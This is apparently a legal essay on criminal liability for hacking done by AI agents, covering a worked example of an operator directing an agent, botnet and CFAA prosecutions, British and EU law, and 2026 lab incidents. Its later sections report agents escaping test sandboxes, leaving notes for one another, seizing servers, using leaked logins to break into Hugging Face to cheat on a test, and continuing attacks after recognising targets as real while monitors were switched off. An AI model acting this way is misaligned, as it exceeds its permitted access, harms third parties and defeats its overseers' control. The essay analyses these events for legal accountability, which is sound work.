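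Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, explains that criminal law has traditionally held a technology's operator responsible. It argues that generative AI blurs the line between a tool and an independent actor because its behaviour is hard to predict. This unpredictability matters much less when the operator wanted the break-in and the agent only found an unexpected way in. According to the guide, acting "knowingly" usually means being aware of the facts that make the conduct criminal. A person who orders a break-in at a stranger's company knows those facts even if he cannot explain how the agent got in.

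Using an agent can make a guilty mind easier to prove, because the operator has to write down what he wants it to do. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes how a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. The records that researchers recovered from servers the attacker controlled contained 1,088 prompts, which led the AI to run 5,317 commands. A jury in this case would have roughly one written instruction for every five commands, whereas juries in ordinary hacking trials often have to infer the defendant's purpose from the commands alone.

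Prosecutors can't count on finding such a record. An operator who runs an open-weight model on his own machine can delete the logs, and one who poses as a security tester leaves misleading logs. Prosecutors can expose that lie fairly easily, though, because the supposed client can testify that it never hired him.

### A worked example

Suppose Martin pays for an AI agent and rents a server. He tells the agent to take over as many internet cameras as it can, and within a week it has infected 3,000 by trying factory passwords. He then has it break into an accountancy firm's network, where it copies client files and uses a stolen login to redirect a $40,000 payment to an account he controls. During the break-in, the firm's billing server crashes, which Martin had not asked for.

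Next he orders the cameras to flood an online shop with traffic, and emails the owner a demand for $20,000. He tries the same attack on a second shop, but it fails. His friend Paul supplies the bank account for the payment in return for a fifth of the money.

| Charge | Evidence of the act | Evidence of Martin's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from the firm | Login records, the copied files, and the firm's testimony that he had no permission | His instruction to break into the firm |
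| Fraud against the firm's client | Bank records, and logs linking the stolen login to the payment | Messages in which he planned to redirect the money |
| Intentional damage to the cameras | The same malicious program on at least ten cameras, infected within a year | His order to take them over |
| Intentional damage to the shop's website | Traffic records, and the shop's lost sales and repair bills | His order to flood the site, shortly before he demanded money |
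| Reckless damage to the billing server | Crash reports and repair bills | A warning from the agent that its method might crash old servers, and his reply telling it to go on |
| Extortion of the shop | The email | The demand for $20,000 |
| Attempted damage to the second shop's website | Commands that the cameras received but could not carry out | His order to attack it |
| Conspiracy with Paul | Messages agreeing how to split the money, and the transfers | Messages showing that both men meant the crimes to happen |

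For every charge, the prosecutor must also prove that Martin was the person giving the instructions, which may be the hardest part of the case.

Martin's use of AI most affects the charge of reckless damage. If the logs contain no warning and he didn't otherwise know of the danger, the prosecutor can't show that he disregarded a risk he was aware of. He would still be guilty of causing damage and loss, because he intended the break-in and that offence requires no particular state of mind about the crash, but the maximum sentence would fall from five years to one. A person who deliberately sends an agent into someone else's network is therefore criminally responsible, to some extent, for damage it causes there by accident.

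The fraud charge depends on the payment. If the agent had just looked through the firm's accounts, the prosecutor would probably charge Martin only with obtaining information. That would still be a felony if he did it for profit or to further another crime.

### Recent prosecutions

Recent plea agreements have contained far fewer charges than Martin's. Prosecutors charged Ethan Foltz in August 2025 with running the Rapper Bot botnet, and a year later he agreed to plead guilty to a single count of aiding and abetting computer intrusions. According to the agreement, as reported by Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026), Foltz developed and ran the botnet from about January 2021 until August 2025, and used it to launch attacks for himself and for paying customers. Between April and August 2025, it carried out at least 370,000 attacks on at least 18,000 victims. He faces up to ten years in prison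 and a fine of $250,000. When the agreement became public on 21 August 2026, he had not yet entered his plea, so the judge had not set a sentencing date.

Some of Foltz's customers allegedly used the attacks to extort money, and the U.S. Department of Justice estimated that one large 30-second attack cost a victim between $500 and $10,000. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a site known for exposing botnet operators, prosecutors say that Foltz and a partner never used the botnet against the site because they wanted to avoid police attention. Such efforts can help show that a defendant knew what he was doing.

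Rapper Bot grew out of Mirai, a 2016 botnet whose source code is public, as CyberInsider's *US Authorities Shut Down Rapper Bot Malware and Charged Admin* notes. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiring to violate the CFAA. A federal judge in Alaska sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, after they gave the FBI extensive help with other cases. A court in New Jersey later ordered one of them, Paras Jha, to pay $8.6 million and serve six months of home confinement for attacks on Rutgers University. The CFAA's maximum penalties are therefore a poor guide to what a cooperative defendant will receive.

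Prosecutors often add charges from outside the CFAA because those charges carry heavier penalties. Cameron Wagenius, a former American soldier, took part in a scheme to steal records from telecommunications companies and demand money for keeping them private. SecurityWeek reported that he pleaded guilty to extortion, identity theft and conspiracy to commit wire fraud, the last of which carries up to 20 years in prison. The identity theft charges could add a mandatory two years to his sentence. In September 2026 a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and ordered him to repay $294,978, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Soldier Sentenced for Hacking and Extortion Scheme* (2026).

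Convictions for attacks carried out mostly by AI are hard to find. In Ryan Kramer's recent case, an AI tool attracted the victims but did none of the hacking. 404 Media's *Man Who Hacked Disney With Malicious AI Tool Pleads Guilty* explains that Kramer tampered with a popular program for making AI images, so that people who wanted to use it installed his malicious software. He admitted obtaining information from a computer and threatening to damage one. Hoodline (2026) reported that a judge sentenced him to 15 months.

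A Japanese case from October 2024 comes closer. A man named Hayashi used generative AI to create ransomware and told police he had thought he "could do anything if I asked AI". Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI* reports that the judge suspended his three-year prison sentence because he had confessed and shown remorse. Hayashi had apparently never used the ransomware. His conviction shows that a court will not excuse a person just because AI wrote the code, but the judge did not have to decide who was responsible for an agent's choices during a break-in.

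### Whether renting out a botnet is a crime

The CFAA has long had a gap that affects people who sell or rent out botnets. Building a botnet is a crime because it requires breaking into other people's devices, and attacking someone with one is also a crime. But a broker may do neither. He may buy control of a botnet that somebody else built and sell it to a customer who chooses the victims.

The Act's only ban on trafficking, (a)(6), covers passwords "or similar information". Selling control of 10,000 infected cameras may therefore not be an offence, even though selling one stolen password with intent to defraud is. Prosecutors could charge the seller with intentional damage, but he can say that he only wanted the money and didn't know what the buyer planned. Conspiracy and aiding and abetting raise the same problem, since both require him to have intended the crime. Proving wilful blindness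 probably wouldn't help, because it can substitute for knowledge but not for intention.

The Justice Department asked Congress to deal with this in 2014, when Leslie Caldwell, a senior official, told a Senate subcommittee that the Act did not clearly cover trade in access to botnets. The next year, the department described an undercover investigation in which a seller had offered thousands of infected computers. Prosecutors could not charge him because they did not know whether he had created the botnet or was only selling it. President Obama also called for stronger powers against people who sell botnets.

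Berris describes a later bill, the International Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2021, which would have made it a crime to traffic in "the means of access" to a protected computer. The seller would have had to know, or have reason to know, both that someone had already damaged the computer illegally and that the buyer planned to damage a computer or break certain other laws. "Reason to know" is much easier to prove than intention, so the bill would have exposed brokers to prosecution even if they were careful not to ask questions.

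Congress has not passed such a change. PolicyRisk's *Fraud and Related Activity in Connection with Computers*, an April 2026 summary of the Act, lists trade in passwords but not trade in botnets. Texas has its own law against trafficking in botnets.

The gap is narrower in practice. Prosecutors have obtained guilty pleas from several sellers, including an Arizona man who was sentenced in 2012 to 30 months in prison for selling access to botnets. They can also charge a seller with the original break-in if they can prove that he carried it out. Catalin Dragomir, a Romanian, broke into a computer in an Oregon state government office and sold access to it. He pleaded guilty to obtaining information and aggravated identity theft, according to the Justice Department's *Romanian National Pleads Guilty to Selling Access to Networks*. ThaiCERT's *U.S. Court Sentences Romanian Hacker to Nearly Five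 Years in Prison* (2026) reports that he was sentenced to four years and eight months.

A seller who knows who his customers are also risks conviction. Just Security suggests that juries more readily infer a criminal purpose when a service mainly helps criminals than when it treats them like any other customer. A parcel company has millions of honest customers, but it is hard to imagine an honest reason to rent a stranger's hacked camera. The gap mostly protects a broker who did not build the botnet, kept no incriminating messages and refuses to plead guilty.

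### British and European law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers much the same conduct in fewer offences. Section 1 applies to a person who causes a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access to a program or data and knowing that he has no permission. He doesn't need to have a particular computer in mind, so section 1 easily covers someone who orders an AI agent to break into any camera it can find. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

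Section 3 covers damage, including DDoS attacks. It applies to a person who knows that an act is unauthorised and either intends to impair a computer or is reckless about doing so. Causing an act counts as doing it, so the section again fits someone who gives orders to an agent. The maximum sentence is ten years for both intent and recklessness, so in Martin's case it would matter less which of the two a British prosecutor could prove for the billing server. But Britain has no equivalent of the American offence of accidentally causing damage and loss during a deliberate break-in, so Martin would probably face only the access offence if he was unaware of the risk.

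Section 3ZA, which Parliament added in 2015, covers attacks that cause, or create a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The attacker must intend such damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life for the most serious threats to people's lives and national security.

British law also covers the botnet broker. Section 3A makes it an offence to supply a program or data while believing that it is likely to be used in computer misuse, which would include the password to a botnet's control panel. Belief is easier to prove than the shared purpose an American prosecutor would need, although the maximum sentence is only two years.

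British reformers have mostly worried about honest security researchers, who can break the law by testing systems without permission. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was working on a legal defence for them. Such a defence would not help someone who attacks on purpose, unless it were so loose that criminals could use it by posing as researchers.

The European Union's Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish illegal access, interference with systems and data, and dealing in hacking tools. For most of these offences, each country must set a maximum sentence of at least two years. The maximum must be at least three years for intentional interference that affects a significant number of systems, a provision aimed at botnets, and at least five years if a criminal organisation carries out the interference, the damage is serious or the target is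 critical infrastructure.

Two of the directive's provisions are harder to apply to AI-run attacks. The directive requires countries to punish illegal access only when the intruder gets past a security measure, so they may not have to punish access to a camera with no password. The heavier penalty for attacks on many systems requires a tool "designed or adapted primarily" for such offences. Prosecutors would do better to rely on the malicious program that the AI agent installs on the cameras, which is designed primarily for crime, because a general-purpose agent is not.

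### Whether these laws are technology-neutral

Some scholars doubt that laws from before the AI boom can keep up. Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, argue that cybercrime laws age quickly because lawmakers often write them for specific technologies. Their argument covers a wide range of offences, including deepfakes and cloned identities as well as hacking. A blogger writing as profvictoria, in *The Dark Side*, also expects legislators to need a specific law on AI cybercrime, but she observes that prosecutors have mostly dealt with AI-assisted crime under existing laws on fraud, computer crime and extortion.

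Existing laws are neutral enough about technology to cover deliberate break-ins that use AI. The main offences in the CFAA are entering a computer, damaging it and making threats, and they apply whatever method the attacker uses. The act's definition of a computer is partly dated, since it still excludes automated typewriters and hand-held calculators, but it also covers web cameras, which nobody could have bought in 1984.

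Do and Selvadurai's criticism is more justified for the rules on trafficking. Congress named passwords in the ban because people were swapping them on electronic bulletin boards in the 1980s, so botnet brokers can still argue that the ban doesn't apply to them. The EU's penalty for attacks on many systems has a similar weakness, since it depends on the tool's purpose.

Governments can also respond to AI by punishing existing crimes more severely when someone uses AI to commit them, much as a court might if the person had used a weapon. In February 2024 the American deputy attorney general, Lisa Monaco, announced that prosecutors would seek stricter sentences in such cases.

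Prosecutors may also be unable to charge conspiracy when an attacker uses AI instead of accomplices. Conspiracy requires an agreement with at least one other person, and an AI agent almost certainly doesn't count as one. Martin could be charged with conspiracy only because he brought in Paul. If Martin had arranged the bank account himself and left everything else to the agent, the prosecutor could not have brought that charge or offered Paul a lighter sentence to testify against him.

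## When an AI agent breaks in without being told to

Martin, the invented attacker with 3,000 hijacked cameras, told his agent whose computers to break into. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody at either company had told them to. In these autonomous intrusions, the companies were both the developers and the operators. Their agents did much the same things as Martin's, but it is far harder to find a person with a guilty state of mind.

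### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the systems that run its live service. It did not know which model was behind the attack, which it reported to law enforcement.

Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacker was a group of its own models. It had been testing their hacking ability with ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The models worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. Their only link to the outside was a server for installing software packages. The models got past that server, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the test's solutions, and broke in to cheat.

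The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent part of that period getting to Hugging Face through other companies' services. They were inside its own systems for roughly two and a half days, according to a passage of the timeline reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to hacking tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they also broke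 into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets.

OpenAI had reduced its safeguards on purpose, because filters that stop a model from hacking also hide how well it can hack. The models refused fewer hacking requests than usual and ran without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI also did not run its monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company also found that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

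For criminal liability, the most important part of OpenAI's account is what its staff knew at each stage.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left notes for one another on the package server and used it to reach the internet | One internal team saw an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server | An alert led responders to the hacking test; they advised that it did not have to stop |
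| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Discovered the takeover, shut the server down, fixed the flaws they knew of and resumed testing |
| 8–10 July | Got back online and found 14 exposed logins for Hugging Face | Did not detect the activity |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the break-in |
| 17 July | Were still attacking OpenAI's own network | Asked Hugging Face, as one of its customers, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
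| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research servers | Investigated an alert, stopped the tests and connected the agents to Hugging Face |

The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the notes or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some of the early warning signs.

### Anthropic's three incidents and later cases

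OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that these runs affected three organisations and that the earliest incidents dated from April. It had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

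In each run, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Claude was told that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, knew that the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between them. Anthropic had left off the filters and monitoring it uses for its public models, but had kept the models' safety training.

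Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real in its written reasoning but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but mistakenly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real.

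Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models were in an environment that was already open, whereas OpenAI's broke out of a closed one. A court may also treat the two companies differently, because OpenAI's staff had seen earlier escapes of this kind and Anthropic's had not.

Meta and Google later made similar disclosures, Tucker (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Meta blamed a misconfiguration. By the end of September, OpenAI had also said that its models had accessed Australian government systems. Johnson (2026) called such break-ins "seemingly routine" in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*.

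### Testing the incidents against the CFAA

Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. The other elements of the main offences are mostly present in both companies' cases.

| What a prosecutor must prove | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A protected computer | Yes, Hugging Face's servers were online | Yes, all three organisations had systems online |
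| No authorisation | Yes, agents used other people's logins and unknown software flaws | Yes where a model guessed or stole a login; less certain where an entry point had no password |
| Information obtained, or damage caused | Both, including private code and data | Information, including login details; probably damage |
| A person who intended the access | Nobody, on the known facts | Nobody, on the known facts |

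The damage could be serious enough for a felony. The Act's threshold is ten damaged computers in a year. Agents ran commands on 41 servers at Hugging Face, and the package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. To count these computers as damaged, prosecutors would have to persuade a court to follow the New York decision that a computer is damaged when someone other than its owner makes it run commands. They could instead rely on the cost of investigating and repairing the systems, which would probably exceed $5,000 for Hugging Face.

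The last row of the table is the obstacle to prosecution. A model isn't a legal person, so prosecutors have to charge a human being or a company. Staff at both companies did intend their models to hack, but only into test systems that the companies were entitled to attack.

Criminal law sometimes lets intention carry over from one victim to another. If a man shoots at his enemy and kills a bystander, he is guilty of murder. This rule would not help a prosecutor here, because it requires the original intention to be criminal. The laboratories are more like someone who fires at a paper target on a shooting range and hits a passer-by behind it. He may have been careless or reckless, but he did not intend to shoot anyone, so there is no criminal intention to carry over.

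Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He also doubted that amending the Act would help, since such laws are supposed to apply regardless of the technology used. Kiran Raj, another former senior official at the department, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say any of the companies intended the break-ins.

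### Ballard Spahr's recklessness theory

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think in *AI Gone Rogue* that the offence of reckless damage in section (a)(5)(B) of the Act may offer a way round the problem. They argue that a company could be reckless if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disables the safeguards and leaves the model even a restricted connection to the internet.

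The wording of the offence makes this difficult. The defendant must "intentionally" access a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly" cause damage, so recklessness about the access is not enough. Martin could be guilty of recklessly damaging the billing server only because he had meant to enter the accountancy firm's network. The Ballard Spahr lawyers describe a company that was reckless about the access itself, because it took the risk that a model would escape and enter a stranger's computer. The Act contains no offence of reckless access, though some reformers want Congress to create one.

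The lesser offence of causing damage and loss, (a)(5)(C), also requires intentional access, so a prosecutor could not avoid this problem by charging it instead. A victim who sues under the Act faces the same problem, because the right to sue depends on a violation.

Cohen and colleagues support their theory with a civil case from Georgia, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021). A software update that Porsche sent to customers' cars caused damage the company had not intended. The court held that the owner had adequately alleged the intent the Act requires. But Porsche meant to send the update to those cars and was mistaken about what it would do there, whereas OpenAI did not mean its models to reach Hugging Face at all.

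If the Act did punish reckless access, OpenAI would face more legal risk than Anthropic. Its responders knew by 5 July that agents in the same kind of test had taken over an internal server, and the company resumed testing two days later without the monitors that might have caught a second escape. OpenAI could argue that it had repaired the known flaws first and that the agents then used one nobody had discovered. A jury would have to decide whether the remaining risk was unjustified. Anthropic's staff did not know that the test machines were online. They could have found out by checking, but failing to notice a danger is usually negligence, because recklessness requires awareness of the danger.

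The Ballard Spahr lawyers advise companies to record why they reduced each safeguard, what containment they relied on and who approved the decision. A careful record could show that the company had good reason to think the risk was small. It could also prove that the people who signed it knew of the risk, which a prosecutor would otherwise have to establish from emails and testimony. The advice is still sensible, because a company that keeps no record may find it hard to show that anybody considered the risk.

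### How the laboratories differ from Robert Morris

In his post about the Hugging Face attack, Schneier asked why the authorities weren't prosecuting OpenAI under the CFAA, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, which "was also an experiment that escaped the lab". Robert Morris's program, like OpenAI's agents, picked its own targets and did far more than its creator expected. Morris was not trying to steal anything or bring down the computers that his worm overloaded in 1988.

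He argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended that harm. A federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), holding that "intentionally", in the version of the Act then in force, applied to entering the computers and not to the damage that followed. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but (a)(5)(B) and (a)(5)(C) still work this way.

The decision helps prosecutors only if they can prove intentional access, as they could against Morris. He wrote the worm to spread to other people's computers by guessing passwords and exploiting software flaws. Even if it had worked exactly as he planned, it would have entered thousands of machines without permission, whereas no agent would have touched a computer outside OpenAI if the company's test had gone as planned.

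A closer comparison would be if Morris had built his worm to study it on a sealed laboratory network, without knowing that one of the machines was connected to the outside. He might have been reckless, especially if an earlier worm had escaped its sealed network the week before. But the reasoning used to convict the real Morris would not have applied, because he would not have meant to enter anyone else's computer.

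Schneier also thought the break-in would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. He is probably right about the politics, but the CFAA would still require the same proof of intent. American investigators might, however, be much slower to accept a foreign laboratory's word that the break-in was an accident.

### What the staff knew

Justice Department policy makes a charge even harder to bring. Under a passage in the department's manual that Johnson quotes, prosecutors should be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorized. Judges don't have to apply the manual, but federal prosecutors are expected to follow it.

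On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, which it would hardly have done if it knew it had broken in. This is strong evidence that its security staff lacked this awareness. When staff discovered the connection three days later, they informed Hugging Face and stopped the tests. If they had left the agents running, prosecutors could have argued that any later access was intentional.

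Prosecutors might try to prove wilful blindness instead. In *Global-Tech*, the defendant copied a competitor's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents but did not tell him about the copying. The Court concluded that the company had believed the fryer was probably patented and had deliberately avoided finding out. It rejected a looser test that required only deliberate indifference to a known risk.

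The laboratories' mistakes look more like the indifference that the Court considered insufficient, and in Anthropic's case perhaps not even that. OpenAI's responders investigated the alerts they received. They misjudged the June alert and did not pass on everything they learned, but there is no sign that they avoided information for fear of what it would show. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly. To meet the *Global-Tech* test, a manager would have to do something more like the lawyer-shopping in that case, such as ordering her staff not to read the network logs because she suspected that test agents were getting into outsiders' systems.

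Even then, wilful blindness would establish only that she knew. The prosecutor would still have to argue that someone who keeps a test running while knowing it is breaking into a stranger's computer intends the break-in, and a jury might well accept that argument.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents were capable of. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, a company that lets it happen again is acting knowingly.

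Repeated incidents teach companies that agents sometimes break out, but that is different from knowing that a particular test will lead to a break-in. Criminal lawyers usually say that people know a result will follow only if they are practically certain of it. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. An employee who started one more run under the same conditions would have had good reason to expect no break-in.

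Kajunju's argument is stronger when applied to the whole testing programme. A laboratory that repeated all 141,006 runs without changing anything could expect about six more break-ins. Courts have generally been reluctant to treat this kind of statistical prediction as knowledge in the criminal sense. A construction company that builds enough skyscrapers can predict that some of its workers will die, but it doesn't knowingly kill them. The prediction is much more useful for proving recklessness, because a company that has seen the figures and takes no new precautions is consciously accepting the risk.

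It also matters when each company learned what had happened. Claude's first break-ins were in April, but Anthropic did not discover them until July, so they could not have served as a warning before then. OpenAI cannot fully claim surprise, because in late May, more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission, though not breaking into another company.

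### Charging the company

Prosecutors can charge a company as well as the people who work for it. The Supreme Court upheld corporate criminal liability in 1909, in a case against the New York Central railroad. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways courts have applied it since. One is to hold the company responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs, a doctrine called respondeat superior. The other is to treat the intentions of senior officers as the company's own. Either way, the court needs a human whose state of mind it can attribute to the company.

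If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face herself to steal the test solutions and improve her model's score, she would be guilty of obtaining information without authorisation. OpenAI could be guilty too, because she would have acted as part of her job and at least partly for the company's benefit. When an agent breaks in for the same reason, no employee is guilty, so there is no intention to attribute to OpenAI.

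Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, used this contrast at a Senate hearing on 30 September (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He suggested taking any of the long reports on the incident and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he told the senators, would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

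He is right about the conduct. In its written reasoning, one agent described "attacking third-party HF using leaked token" and called this "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution. If an employee had written that, a prosecutor would have little left to prove. But replacing the agent with an employee adds a person who understood what was happening, which the real case lacks, since nobody at OpenAI read the agent's reasoning until after the break-in.

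Ohm's test gives a less clear answer for Anthropic. An employee whose managers had assured her in writing that everything was a simulation would have a good defence as long as she honestly believed them. That defence would be weakest for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 continued after identifying the company as real, although in two of them its reasoning still treated the company as part of the exercise.

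A prosecutor might try to establish a company's guilty mind by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to do this when deciding what the bank knew. At OpenAI, one team knew about the forbidden internet access, and responders knew that agents had taken over a server. Together, these facts would mean that the company knew its test agents could escape and attack systems outside their task, but not that it knew they were in Hugging Face's computers. Courts have also been wary of combining employees' knowledge to find an intention that no single employee had.

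Even if convicted, a company can't be sent to prison, and Mukherjee and Chang note the long debate over whether fines adequately punish or deter companies. A laboratory may care more about the damage to its reputation and the conditions a court could attach to its sentence than about a fine.

### Tracing fault through the AI system

Mukherjee and Chang propose a method that would make it harder for people to avoid responsibility by blaming their agents. They illustrate the problem with a hypothetical user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the agents. The user asked for something apparently lawful, and the developer can say it supplied a general-purpose tool.

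They propose treating the system's behaviour as evidence about the people who built and used it, without making the AI a legal person. They find a precedent in Roman law. Slaves had no legal personality, but creditors could make a master pay for business his slave had conducted. The master was fully liable if he had ordered the transaction. If it was part of managing a fund he had entrusted to the slave, he was liable only up to the fund's value.

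Under this method, called operational agency, a court would examine how strongly the system pursued goals, how well it predicted the consequences of its actions, and what safety measures it had. These serve as proxies for intent, foresight and the standard of care, respectively. The court would then draw a graph showing how the developer, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI agents influenced one another, and use it to divide the blame among the people and organisations.

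In the Hugging Face case, the graph would lead back to several decisions at OpenAI. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. During a training run that contributed to the model, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more common, and training reinforced them. Staff then gave the model hacking tasks, some of which may have been unsolvable, and ran it without the usual monitors. The graph would also include people outside OpenAI, such as the supplier of the flawed package server and the Hugging Face users whose login details were exposed online, though most of them contributed much less.

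This would be a useful way to organise the evidence in a negligence lawsuit, where the court has to decide who should have been more careful. It would be less useful in a prosecution under the CFAA. The agents' pursuit of their goal shows what OpenAI's staff intended only to the extent that the staff chose that goal, and they chose to have the models attack a test system. A court that treated the agents' apparent purpose as the staff's own would convict people for an intention they did not have. Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies cover subjects such as car accidents, biased hiring and price-fixing, where the law often requires less than criminal intent.

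### Whether anyone has been charged

The FBI had not publicly announced any investigation by 24 September, more than two months after Hugging Face reported the break-in, according to Tucker. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reported on 2 December that Republicans were complaining about the federal government's failure to enforce existing laws. This suggests that prosecutors had still not charged anyone, although an investigation could be under way in secret. A civil lawsuit against OpenAI began in California in September.

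Attorney General Todd Blanche has not ruled out a prosecution, and said that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who broke criminal law. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one. He did not settle which offence would fit, but prosecutors using the CFAA would have to prove intentional access.

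FBI director Kash Patel described a narrower target, telling Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have done that, so the FBI would not pursue either company if it followed his description.

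## Proposals to extend hacking law to careless operators and to developers

Current law gives little protection to the kind of developer Patel had in mind, one that builds a model in order to commit crimes. It gives much more to a developer whose customer misuses an ordinary model, because American law requires far more than carelessness before treating someone as a partner in another person's crime. After the break-ins of 2026, two senators proposed a lower standard for AI companies and for anyone who runs an AI agent.

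### When someone else misuses the model

To prove aiding and abetting, a prosecutor must show that the defendant did something to help the crime and wanted it to succeed. To prove conspiracy, the prosecutor must show that the defendant joined an agreement to commit the crime and intended that someone carry it out. Knowing that some customers are criminals is not enough for either charge. Google had no agreement with Bandcampro beyond its ordinary terms of service, and there is no sign that anyone at the company wanted him to break into a dental clinic.

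Just Security uses two prosecutions to illustrate the difference between knowing about a crime and wanting it to happen. Staff at Backpage, a website known for prostitution adverts, rewrote adverts to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. FedEx allegedly kept delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, and after police had arrested some of the owners. But it gave the pharmacies the same service as its other customers, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

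An AI company would resemble Backpage if it removed a model's refusals, advertised the model on criminal forums and helped customers hide malware from antivirus programs. A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of people is closer to FedEx, even if it knows a few of them are hackers.

Civil courts make a similar distinction. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting it. They argued that the companies knew the group used their services to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had treated the group's supporters much like any other users.

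AI developers may be slightly more exposed to liability than Twitter was. The Court weighed help and knowledge together, so a defendant who gives more substantial help can be liable with less knowledge. Twitter only carried messages, whereas Gemini wrote Bandcampro's code and ran his commands. A developer that discovered such a customer and kept serving him would have a much weaker defence than one that never noticed him.

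For now, the Justice Department seems unlikely to test these limits. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about cryptocurrency software, but added that the law is neutral about technology. He was describing a policy, which a later official could change.

Prosecutors have occasionally charged defendants who did not intend harm but ignored a serious risk of it. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver but not the company. California prosecutors convicted Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other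 dogs, or got out of control. These cases all concerned deaths, for which state law can punish recklessness. The CFAA does not make it a crime to break into a computer recklessly, so a developer could ignore repeated warnings about an agent without violating it.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

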